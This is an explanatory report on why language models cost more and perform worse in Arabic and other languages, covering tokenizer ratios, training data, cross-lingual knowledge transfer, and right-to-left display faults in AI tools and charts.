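| Tokenizer | French | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (Tekken) | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Google (Gemma 3) | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 1.56 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
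| DeepSeek (V3, V4) | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Meta (Llama 3) | 1.58 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |

Arabic now takes only slightly more tokens than French with most of these tokenizers. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, still takes 2 to 14 times as many as English. The ratio therefore depends on the tokenizer as well as the language.

The ratio also depends on the text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Roy and colleagues found a ratio of 1.44 for Arabic in programming help, close to Serval's 1.43 for news, although their Arabic came from machine translation. Câmara found only 1.19 for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in *Inherited Weights* (2026). A developer can get a reliable figure by counting tokens in the kind of text the product will handle.

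In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenizers in 15 languages and found a similar improvement for Arabic. Arabic took 6.1 times as many tokens per character as English with GPT-2's tokenizer, 2.3 times as many with Llama 3.1's and 1.7 times as many with Mistral Nemo's. The comparison used separate Wikipedia articles, not translations. These ratios probably overstate how many more tokens Arabic needs for the same content, because an Arabic translation tends to have fewer characters than the English original.

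Using Latin letters does not guarantee a low ratio. Yoruba, which is written in Latin letters with added accents and dots, had a ratio of 2.37 in Roy and colleagues' test of GPT-4o's tokenizer, well above Arabic. Switching to Latin letters no longer saves many tokens either. Arimbur and colleagues found that Urdu in Latin letters needed about half as many tokens as Urdu in Arabic script with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 10% more with GPT-4o's. Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, may also save little, although they did not test Arabic.

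A tokenizer with a low ratio can also produce a high bill. The tokenizer of Anthropic's recent Claude models has a ratio of 1.45 for French, which is about average, but it splits all text into more tokens than other tokenizers do. It needed 84,000 tokens for the English news sentences in Serval's test, while the others needed 52,000 to 54,000. Anyone comparing companies' prices should therefore work out the cost of a whole document.

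### Do more tokens lead to worse answers?

A language with a high token ratio often has little text online. If a model does badly in it, the reason could be the number of tokens, a lack of training data, or both.

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy falls as fertility (tokens per word) rises. They used AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 16 African languages with questions from five subjects, and fitted a line for each of ten models on each subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12 cases, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

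The analysis did not adjust for training data, and Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from the tokenizer's. Their results show that a gap can shrink without a better tokenizer. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 use the same tokenizer, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, and R1 scored 23 points lower.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found almost no linear relationship between relative fertility (tokens per word compared with English) and GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests. The correlation across 15 African languages was 0.04. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English, and GPT-4o answered 59% of the Amharic questions correctly. Wolof needed only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o answered just 37% correctly. Somide suggests that GPT-4o's training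 data contained much more Amharic than Wolof.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. For GPT-4o alone, Lundin and colleagues found a significant slope in only one of five subjects, and it was no longer significant after the correction. Fifteen languages are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Chiu tried to adjust for some of the other causes, using data from seven open models in 11 languages, including Arabic, on a harder exam called MMLU-ProX. The analysis gave each model its own baseline and allowed for model size, so it mainly compared languages within the same model.

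The share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole predicted accuracy best. Scores were 5.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in this share. The difference was 4.3 points after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, and 5.2 after adjusting for the share of the tokenizer's vocabulary in the language's script. Fertility was a much less reliable predictor. Its effect was significant with the script adjustment, but not with the Wikipedia adjustment or when controlling only for model size.

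If keeping words whole helps, Arabic is at a disadvantage. Most of the tokenizers Chiu tested keep less than 1% of Arabic words whole, partly because Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to other words. But Chiu's results do not show that the tokenizer caused the higher scores. Languages with more whole words may have had more training data, and the number of Wikipedia articles is only a rough guide to how much text a model was trained on in a language.

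Experiments that train models with different tokenizers on the same data can give a clearer answer. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews several, in which fertility did not always predict a model's results and a tokenizer designed to produce as few tokens as possible did not lead to better models. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 54 tokenizers, giving Tamil more vocabulary entries meant that Tamil text took fewer tokens but was harder for the model to predict. One possible reason is that some of the new tokens were so rare in the training data that the model learned little about them.

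Where a tokenizer cuts a word may also matter. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) shows that Arabic tokenizers that produce a similar number of tokens per word differ widely in how well their cuts match the meaningful parts of a word. On this evidence, extra tokens cost money and take up space, but nobody has shown that they are a main cause of wrong answers.

### Arabic with vowel marks

Adding vowel marks to a text can increase the number of tokens without changing the words. Each mark is a separate character, and tokenizers have few entries for letters with marks. How often this matters depends on the kind of text. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection in which 83% of the words in children's texts have at least one mark, compared with 1.3% in news.

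One study tested nine models on three Arabic multiple-choice tests, each in three versions: without diacritics, with the few in the original text, and with full diacritics added by software. Average accuracy was 62.7% without diacritics, 62.8% with the original ones and 56.2% with full diacritics. Even on questions that originally had some diacritics, removing them changed the average by less than half a percentage point.

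The results for six of the models are below. The tokens per word come from a separate collection of Arabic text.

| Model | Tokens per word, no marks | Tokens per word, full marks | Accuracy, no marks | Accuracy, original marks | Accuracy, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 60.9% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| ALLaM 7B | 1.4 | 4.0 | 63.5% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
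| Jais 2 8B | 1.9 | 10.1 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 58.3% | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| Jais 13B | 1.9 | 9.3 | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.6% |

Adding full diacritical marks lowered accuracy for every model, but the models that used the most tokens did not always lose the most accuracy. Llama 3.1 lost 12 points at 5.8 tokens per word, while Qwen3 lost 3 points at 7.8. GPT-4o needed more than twice as many tokens as it did without the marks and lost less than 1 point.

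So something other than the number of tokens must contribute. Fully marked text is rare, so the smaller models may have been trained on little of it. The software that added the marks also gets only 88.9% of words right, and a wrong mark can turn one word into another. Correct marks, such as those in a printed children's book, might do less harm.

Removing full diacritics from Arabic text before it reaches a small model might improve the model's answers and would certainly save tokens. It would also remove information that some questions depend on, such as whether q-b-l means "before" or "he kissed".

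## Why do models know and reason less well in some languages?

Token counts only partly explain why a model answers better in some languages than in others. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier research and concludes that developers' choices contribute more to the gaps than any inherent difficulty in modeling particular languages.

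Human learners give some reason to expect this. Children everywhere learn the language around them, and skilled adults read about equally well in different writing systems. But a model learns only from text, so spelling and word structure could matter more to it than to a child, who hears the language first.

### Are some languages harder to model?

Text takes up more bytes in some scripts, and spelling variation can split the evidence about a word among several forms. In Arabic, this happens because vowel marks are optional and because one word can have many Arabizi spellings. Shani and colleagues also report that converting text in a low-resource language into a script the model already handles well can improve results, so the script must have been part of the problem in those cases.

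Arabic word structure is a more plausible source of difficulty. The single word وسيكتبونها (*wa-sa-yaktubunaha*) means "and they will write it". A language that builds words this way has many word forms, each of them rare. An early comparison of 21 languages found that models did worse in languages with richer word structure, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form. Later studies split words at meaningful boundaries or gave each language a comparable amount of content, and found much smaller differences.

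Developers often measure training data in tokens, which makes unequal content easy to overlook. If Arabic needs 1.43 tokens for every token of the same text in English, an equal number of tokens contains only 70% as much content in Arabic. Several studies narrowed the gaps by correcting for this difference.

Finally, one network uses the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for every language. Training on one language can help with a related language that has little training data, but training on very different languages can push the same parameters in opposite directions.

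This evidence doesn't fully support the claim that no language is harder than another. The gaps shrink in these studies but don't always disappear, and the number of different words in a language still predicts how difficult it is. Many of the studies measure only how well a model predicts text, and Shani and colleagues warn that a model can do this well and still be unreliable at tasks. Most of the studies also compare languages that differ in several ways at once. Developers can choose how much text to collect in a language, but they are limited by how much exists.

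### How much training text is in each language?

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies a large part of the public web. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares Common Crawl's July 2026 figures with those of W3Techs, a company that surveys websites.

| Language | Share of pages in Common Crawl | Share of websites (W3Techs) |
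|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 49.6% |
| Turkish | 1.35% | 1.6% |
| Persian | 0.70% | 0.9% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.6% |

Common Crawl has about 62 English pages for every Arabic one. Arabic has fewer pages than Turkish or Persian, although it has far more speakers than either.

These figures are shares of pages, not words. Common Crawl's software identifies the main language of each HTML page, so a long article counts the same as a short notice, and PDFs don't count at all. Other methods give very different results. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that 20% of web pages are in English and 3.65% in Arabic, or about five to one. Common Crawl says that its data has always been biased towards English, so Arabic's small share there may partly reflect which sites it visits. But training depends on the text that developers actually collect.

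Processing changes each language's share again. HPLT 3.0, an open collection of about 30 trillion tokens from web archives, is 55% English, while FineWeb, another widely used collection, is 78% English (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, *HPLT 3.0*, 2025). The companies behind the main assistants do not publish a full breakdown of their training data, so the share of Arabic in it is unknown.

### Filters and human feedback

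Developers filter web text to remove spam, menus and badly translated pages. A filter that works in English may fail in other languages, and checking it takes people who read them. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers inspect samples from 23 of the languages in their collection. Most of the "Bosnian" text turned out to be Serbian. Human judgements can also be unreliable, as one Czech reader marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked only 1%. Fragments such as stray menu items appeared in 29% to 43% of the English texts, close to the 35% to 45% in Persian and well above German, where the figure was at most 3%.

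A different problem for the smallest languages is that their text lacks variety. In up to 25 of the collections, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. A model trained on such text may learn the grammar but few of the words people use in a clinic or a bank.

Burchell's 2026 article for the Common Crawl Foundation describes how much work it takes to check Arabic web data carefully. Ten native speakers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute spent about four months rating 30,000 web domains, using 20 articles from each. GPT-4o also judged the domains. It accepted 96% of those that people had rated as high quality and rejected 94% of those that people wanted to discard. But it wrongly rejected medium-quality domains more often than low-quality ones (29% against 23%). This kind of automatic filter can remove the worst domains but can't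 reliably sort the borderline ones.

After training on web text, a model usually learns from human feedback, which includes sample answers and judgements about which of two answers is better (preference data). This feedback can be scarce even in languages with plenty of ordinary text. Persian has a web collection of 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues found limited preference data and few labelled texts in specialist fields. Their review covers public resources, and companies may have more. They did not test whether the shortage leads to worse answers.

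### Is a fact learned in English available in Arabic?

Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model uses something it learned from English text to answer a question in Arabic. Without it, a model would have to learn every fact separately in each language.

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models transfer facts between languages by asking about the same fact in 12 languages. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of the 12, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They used a model to write questions from these articles, and people checked the questions and translations. The test has 384 questions in each language. If a model answers a question correctly in German but not in Hindi, it has probably failed to transfer the fact.

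Gemini 2.0 Pro did best overall of the eight models. When it answered a question correctly in the question's original language, it also answered correctly in another language 65% of the time. The rate was 100% for German questions asked in Indonesian, but only 23.5% for Portuguese questions asked in Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use Latin letters.

With only the question, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 34.5% of questions correctly in both languages. Giving the model the title of the original article raised this to 47.4%, and giving it the article's text in the original language raised it to 94.3%. So the model could read about a fact in one language and answer in another, but it often could not recall the fact without help. The 12 languages tested include Hebrew but not Arabic, and all these models are now old.

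*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied the effect of script in five newer models. It used the same questions and a second set about local knowledge, and adjusted for each model's general ability and its reading comprehension in the language of the question. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the original source shared a script. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

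Names may be part of the reason. The surname القذافي appears in English as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi, and a model has to connect all of these to the same person. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore gave three models the key name in its original spelling at the start of their reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. The 2.1-point gain is a small part of a gap of 12 to 13 points. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, because a translator has to guess how to spell a rare name in another script.

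### Removing facts from the training text

A test like *ECLeKTic* can't show where a model learned something, because a fact with no Hindi Wikipedia article may still appear on other Hindi pages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, removing chosen facts from that text for some versions of the model.

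The test covered 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each one, the model chose from five plausible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Complete except for a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

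Accuracy fell because the sentences about Einstein and the other subjects were missing. The last row rules out the loss of text in general as the cause. Without those sentences, the model scored only 6 points higher than one never trained on Persian, so it could use little of its English knowledge in Persian.

Facts about famous subjects transferred best. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions in the English text, the model correctly answered in Persian about half of the questions it could answer in English. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, it did hardly better than the model without Persian. Most of the Persian subjects in the test, such as historical figures, were in this second group. English text therefore helps least with local facts, which may be what Persian speakers are most likely to ask about.

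Persian uses the Arabic script, so this is the closest evidence for Arabic. But the models had only 572 million parameters, far fewer than a current assistant has, and Oji and colleagues say nobody has run the experiment on larger ones.

### Do models process other languages through English?

If a model stores most of its knowledge in an English-like form, it may have to convert an Arabic question into that form and convert the answer back. Researchers look for this conversion with a method called the logit lens. A model normally predicts the next word from the output of its last layer. The logit lens applies that prediction step to an earlier layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

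*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked how possible answers ranked across the layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, using facts in English and five other languages. When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the English answer usually ranked first around layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

The model got most of the factual questions wrong. In 22% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model did not translate it correctly into the other language. In the remaining 78%, the correct English answer never appeared. Poor vocabulary did not fully explain the first group, because the model could translate 56% of the answers when asked directly but got only 21% of the questions right.

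Lu and colleagues then changed the model's calculation. They measured the average difference between its internal numbers for translation requests and for factual questions, and added this difference to those numbers while the model answered a factual question. When the English answer had already appeared, this raised the share of correct final words from 40% to 68%. A second adjustment strengthened the recall of the fact, and the two together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. None of the languages tested was Arabic, but the result shows that at least this model had knowledge it was failing to use.

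Reasoning seems to work in a similar way. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 study of 11 languages, cut off models' written reasoning on mathematics problems before it was finished. The models often already had the correct answer, especially in languages with a lot of training data. In other languages, their internal predictions also developed much as they did in English.

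### The evidence against an internal English

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show that the answer depends on the measuring method. The logit lens only shows a layer after converting it into words, and that conversion may not suit the middle layers. They compared it with a method that works directly on the model's internal numbers, without converting them into words. This method records which regions the numbers fall into when the model reads each language, then checks which region a new example is closest to.

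The two methods often gave different results for the same internal state. The logit lens pointed to English more often, while the other method pointed to the language of the task. English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, an older model trained mainly on English, but a much weaker one in Apertus, which has more balanced training data.

Other experiments suggest that a model's concepts are not tied to any one language. *Separating Syntax from Language*, a 2026 paper on translation inside models, describes work in which researchers copied internal states from one run of a model into another. This let them change the answer's language and its meaning independently. The paper also cites a finding that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in their training data.

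Both sets of findings would make sense if the middle layers contain concepts shared across languages, and these concepts lie closer to English words when most of the training text is English. The model would then be biased towards English, but it would not necessarily translate every question into English internally.

The influence of English is easier to see in what models write. *I play of the cello*, a November 2026 paper on English bias, cites evidence that models overuse English-like vocabulary and sentence structure in other languages.

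### Competition for capacity

A model has a limited number of parameters, and every language it learns uses some of them. Adding languages can make it worse at those it already handles, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". The effect is hard to isolate because, when the total amount of training data is fixed, adding a language also leaves less data for the others.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that read text as images, added training languages while keeping the amount of data per language fixed. Scores in the four original languages still fell on all five tests. Adding languages in a familiar script lowered scores as much as adding languages in new scripts. A larger model trained on all the languages did better than the small four-language model on every test.

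The effect may be mild in ordinary language models. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much model size and training data must change to maintain performance as languages are added. More languages required a larger model but slightly less data for each language, because data in one language also improved performance in others. Enlarging the model helped more than adding data.

There may also be no fundamental limit on how many languages a model can represent well. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to do this only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take as much extra space as going from 100 to 1,000. The paper found that real models still get worse as languages are added, so current training does not achieve this efficiency.

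*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of models that use only some of their parameters for each token, adds that good average quality across languages does not guarantee good quality in every language.

### Why larger models and longer reasoning help

Larger models have more room for each language, but they also know more in general. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, separate these two effects. They asked each model every question ten times in its source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the others. If *s* is the share of correct answers in the source language and *t* the average share in the others, they fit the line

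t = m × s

The slope *m* measures transfer. If *m* is 0.8 and the model always gets a question right in English, it should get that question right about eight times in ten in another language.

By this measure, OpenAI's open models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters transfer knowledge between languages equally well on *ECLeKTic*, with a slope of about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly outside the source language (25.4%, compared with 18.0% for the smaller one) only because it had learned more facts.

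Google's Gemma 3 shows the opposite problem with simple comparisons. On a multiple-choice exam, the gap between English and other languages grew from 2.7 points in the 1-billion-parameter version to 6.4 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, even though the slope improved from 0.58 to 0.77. The smaller model had a small gap because it was bad in English too. Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found that transfer improves more slowly with size than accuracy suggests, but that newer models are clearly better at it than older ones.

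Longer reasoning gives a model time to translate a question, try different spellings of a name and check its answer. The five models in the study of scripts almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two of them on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. One model's score on *ECLeKTic* rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, with most of the gain in scripts other than Latin. Such training adds no new facts, so it can help only when the model has already learned the answer.

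The improvement from DeepSeek V3 to R1 in African languages was larger but is harder to interpret, because R1 had additional training as well as longer reasoning.

### Causes tested by experiment

An experiment that changes one thing and measures the result is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of languages that differ in many ways.

| Possible cause | What researchers did | Type of evidence |
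|---|---|---|
| Too little text about a subject in the language | Oji and colleagues removed the text | Intervention |
| Competition for capacity | The study of pixel models added languages without reducing the data for each | Intervention |
| Failure to use knowledge the model has | Lu and colleagues changed the internal calculation | Intervention |
| Names that differ between scripts | Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original name | Intervention, with a small effect |
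| Other effects of script | Bandarkar and colleagues compared pairs of languages | Correlation |
| Word structure | Researchers compared languages and changed how software splits words | Mostly correlation |
| Weaker filters and less human feedback | Researchers counted and checked the available data | No test of the effect on answers |

The first three interventions used small or unusual models, so they show that these causes are real but not how much each contributes to the gaps in a leading assistant. None of the three measured the effect in Arabic. Repeating the Persian experiment in Arabic would require native speakers to write the test sentences and choose believable wrong answers, and a model whose developers can control all of its training text.

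## What goes wrong when text runs from right to left?

A language model receives typed Arabic in logical order, the order in which it is read, and writes its answer in the same order, so writing direction alone does not make Arabic harder for the model to process.

Direction matters when software displays, edits, copies or draws the text. A model can write a good Arabic answer that appears on screen with its words in the wrong order. A test that checks only the model's text output will miss this fault.

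### How software orders mixed text

Unicode Standard Annex 9 (Unicode Consortium, 2026) sets out the standard method, the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm. Its examples use capitals for right-to-left letters and lowercase for left-to-right letters, so that people who don't read Arabic or Hebrew can follow them. In this notation, an Arabic speaker might type `api DOES NOT WORK?` to ask about an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The correct display is `?KROW TON SEOD api`. The reader starts at the right with "api" and continues left to the question mark.

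The algorithm handles each paragraph separately, starting with its base direction, which is the paragraph's overall direction, and then the type of each character. Letters are strong characters, which have a fixed direction. Most digits are weak characters. They keep their own left-to-right order, but their place in the line depends on the text around them. Spaces and many punctuation marks are neutral. They take the direction of the surrounding text if both sides agree, and the base direction if they don't.

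The software then gives each character a number called its level. Text at even levels runs from left to right, and text at odd levels runs from right to left. Arabic letters have level 1 in either kind of paragraph, while Latin letters have level 2 in a right-to-left paragraph and level 0 in a left-to-right one. Finally, the software works down from the highest level to level 1, at each step reversing every stretch of text at that level or higher.

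| Step | Right-to-left base | Left-to-right base |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | `api DOES NOT WORK?` | `api DOES NOT WORK?` |
| Levels | `222111111111111111` | `000011111111111110` |
| Reverse level 2 | `ipa DOES NOT WORK?` | (no level 2) |
| Reverse level 1 and above | `?KROW TON SEOD api` | `api KROW TON SEOD?` |

The stored text is the same in both columns, so a model would receive the same question. But an Arabic reader, starting from the right, sees the question mark first and "api" last in the second version. The Arabic question mark (؟) is a strong character, so it would stay beside "WORK" in both versions, but "api" would still be in the wrong place.

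### Why automatic detection fails

If nothing else sets the base direction, the algorithm uses the direction of the first strong character. In the example, that is the *a* of "api", so the algorithm treats the Arabic sentence as a left-to-right paragraph. The rule works for most text, but Arabic messages about software, companies or products can easily begin with a Latin name. W3C's *Support for bidi text in strings* notes that many developers assume the rule is reliable.

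An app could instead use the direction of most of the letters. "DOES NOT WORK" has 11 letters and "api" has three, so this would give the correct direction here. However, a short Arabic request followed by a long English error message in the same paragraph would then run from left to right. It is safer to set the direction from information the app already has, such as the language of the reply.

### Problems inside a correct paragraph

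Even with the right base direction, text can appear in the wrong order, because words and numbers can affect the order of their neighbours. W3C's *Inline markup and bidirectional text in HTML* gives the example of an English page that lists a restaurant's Hebrew name and its number of reviews. With capitals standing for Hebrew letters, the stored text might be `PIZZA HOUSE - 5 reviews`. The bidirectional algorithm treats the 5 as part of the Hebrew text before it, so the line appears as `5 - ESUOH AZZIP reviews`.

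Lists have a similar problem. Suppose an Arabic answer is written as `LEARN python, java`. The two Latin words and the comma between them form one left-to-right stretch, so the display is `python, java NRAEL`, and a person reading from the right sees "java" first. This could matter a great deal if the items were steps or links to open in sequence.

The algorithm keeps a hyphenated number such as `555-0199` together when it follows Hebrew letters. After Arabic letters, it keeps each group of digits intact but puts the groups in right-to-left order, so the same phone number appears as `0199-555`. The date 2026-12-05 also appears as 05-12-2026, but a date written with slashes keeps its order.

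This rule is useful for a range such as 10-12, which many Arabic readers expect to run from right to left. Goldenberg and Tractinsky point out that a sequence of numbers runs from right to left in eastern Arab countries but from left to right in Hebrew. The algorithm applies the same rule to phone numbers, so the app has to keep them from being reordered.

Code can be displayed misleadingly in both left-to-right and right-to-left paragraphs. The annex gives the example `x + TAV == 1`, where TAV stands for a variable with a Hebrew name. The program checks whether x plus TAV equals 1, but a left-to-right paragraph shows `x + 1 == VAT`, which looks like a check of whether x plus 1 equals TAV. A right-to-left paragraph can garble even code that contains no Arabic or Hebrew. For example, the command `cd /tmp/` appears as `/cd /tmp` because the final slash moves to the left end of the line.

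### Faults in AI coding tools

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, have repeatedly reported these problems. One complaint, *Please Show Response's to RTL for Arabic*, concerns a version from December 2025. Cursor's staff replied that it wasn't a bug, because the program did not yet support right-to-left text.

In 2026, *Arabic + English mixed text is visually reordered incorrectly in Cursor Chat* described English words appearing in unexpected places in Arabic sentences. The user called the program unusable, and staff called the problem "a known limitation" of the chat panel.

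In *Chat UI breaks with mixed Persian/Arabic (RTL) + English (LTR) text*, Pooria_Monfared reported the same fault in a July 2026 version but could still use the program. A staff member said the chat lays out the whole message from left to right, which puts punctuation on the wrong side and scrambles the word order. Cursor had no date for a fix. The staff member said that handling mixed text alongside code blocks and Markdown, the notation assistants use for headings and lists, was harder than turning on automatic detection.

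The main request thread, *Add RTL for chat*, still showed no official fix in late November 2026. Some users had written their own extensions. One aligns each sentence by the language it starts in, so it would probably misalign a right-to-left sentence that starts with "api". A user said the extension did not work in Cursor's agent window, but its developer replied with a screenshot of it working there.

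*Arabic RTL chat text renders with broken BiDi layout on Windows* describes a reply in Cursor where the Arabic word for "press" appeared to the left of a keyboard shortcut instead of to the right. The same reply displayed correctly after the user copied it into Word and set the direction to right-to-left, so the model had written the text in the correct order and only Cursor's display was wrong. Asking the assistant to avoid English words also helped, but this is hardly practical for a programmer.

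Google's developer forum has two similar requests, both undated and without a reply from Google. *Fixing Arabic RTL Support and Auto-titling* describes scrambled Arabic and English, misplaced brackets and wrongly displayed equations in AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. The user also complains that the site gives Arabic conversations English titles. *RTL (Right-to-Left) text direction support* describes garbled punctuation and confusing lists and tables in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. One user there objects to having to rely on unofficial patches to read the tool's replies.

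All of these are reports from individual users. They are good evidence that the faults exist, but they don't show how common the faults are. They are also about tools for programmers, where Arabic messages contain many English terms, so they may not apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

A display fault can also change the text a model receives. If a sentence looks scrambled, the user may move words or brackets until it looks right, which puts the stored characters in the wrong order. The Unicode Consortium says people have done this with brackets, producing text that looked correct but had the wrong underlying structure.

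### Charts with unreadable labels

Assistants can also make charts by writing code, and how the labels appear then depends on the charting software. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) tested charts from SHAP and LIME, two methods that show how much each word contributed to a program's decision, such as marking a comment as hate speech. Both draw their charts with Matplotlib, a widely used Python library.

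The study, from September 2026, found three kinds of fault: labels ran in the wrong direction, Arabic letters did not join, and the charts kept a left-to-right layout. To measure the first two, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels, read them back with an OCR program, and calculated the character error rate (CER).

They compared the default labels with a common workaround, in which a programmer replaces each letter with a code for its joined shape and puts the characters in visual order before drawing them. They also tested their own package, SHAP-RTL.

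| Language | Default, older Matplotlib | Workaround, older Matplotlib | Default, Matplotlib 3.11 | Workaround, Matplotlib 3.11 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

Hebrew letters don't join, so Hebrew's high error rate in the first column comes mainly from the reversed direction. Reversing a word of five different letters alone gives a CER of 0.8, because only the middle letter stays in place.

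Matplotlib 3.11, released in June 2026, corrected the default labels but broke the workaround. The new version puts text in visual order itself, so it reverses text that the workaround has already reversed, without giving an error message. An assistant that learned the workaround from older code could therefore produce an unreadable chart.

The workaround never worked for Urdu because the Nastaliq font in the test did not contain the codes for joined shapes. Nastaliq is a sloping style of the Arabic script that Urdu readers usually expect. The remaining errors in Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the OCR program, which had similar error rates on larger, correctly drawn words. SHAP-RTL does not change the charts' left-to-right layout, and Zia and Malik did not test whether people found the corrected charts easier to understand.

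### Text drawn in images

When an assistant edits text in a picture, the image model usually has to draw the letters itself, without a bidirectional algorithm to order them, so writing direction can be a problem for the model too.

The benchmark *MULTITEXTEDIT* (May 2026) tests this with 300 poster designs, each in 12 languages. The instructions are always in English, and the requested change, such as replacing or moving a word, is the same in every language. A separate AI model scored the results of 12 image-editing systems from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including script accuracy, which covers the shapes of the letters, their marks and their direction.

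| Language | Average score | Points below English | Points below English in script accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.98 | – | – |
| Spanish | 2.80 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Bengali | 2.29 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Arabic | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| Hebrew | 2.13 | 0.86 | 1.55 |

Arabic and Hebrew, the two right-to-left languages, had the largest gaps. In some of their images, the poster's layout was fine but the letters were distorted or in the wrong order. Direction can't be the only cause, though, because Bengali runs from left to right and did almost as badly as Arabic.

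The averages also include some old and weak systems. The best system, Google's Nano Banana 2, scored nearly as high across the other 11 languages (4.00) as in English (4.10). OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 was almost as good in English, at 4.05, but scored only 3.53 in the other languages. The AI judge agreed fairly well with native speakers on a sample of 240 images, but only one person per language checked its scores.

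### How to fix the display

The first fix is to set the base direction of every paragraph, list and table. On a web page, developers do this with the `dir` attribute. The value `rtl` makes a paragraph run from right to left, while `auto` takes the direction from the first strong character. This makes `auto` useful for unknown text, but it still fails on the "api" example. W3C's *Strings on the Web* (draft, July 2026) recommends ways for programs to record the language and direction of the text they exchange, so that the receiving program doesn't have to infer them.

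Next, the app should isolate each phrase that runs the other way, so that it can't affect the order of the text around it. W3C advises developers to wrap each such phrase tightly in markup with its own `dir` value. If the direction of a phrase is unknown, the `bdi` element isolates it and detects its direction. This fixes the examples of the restaurant and the list of programming languages. A phone number in an Arabic sentence needs to be isolated and explicitly set to left-to-right.

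In places that don't allow markup, such as the title of a web page, invisible Unicode characters can do the same job. W3C prefers markup where possible because developers can see and manage it more easily. The Unicode Consortium also warns that removing one of the invisible characters may change how a large part of the text is displayed.

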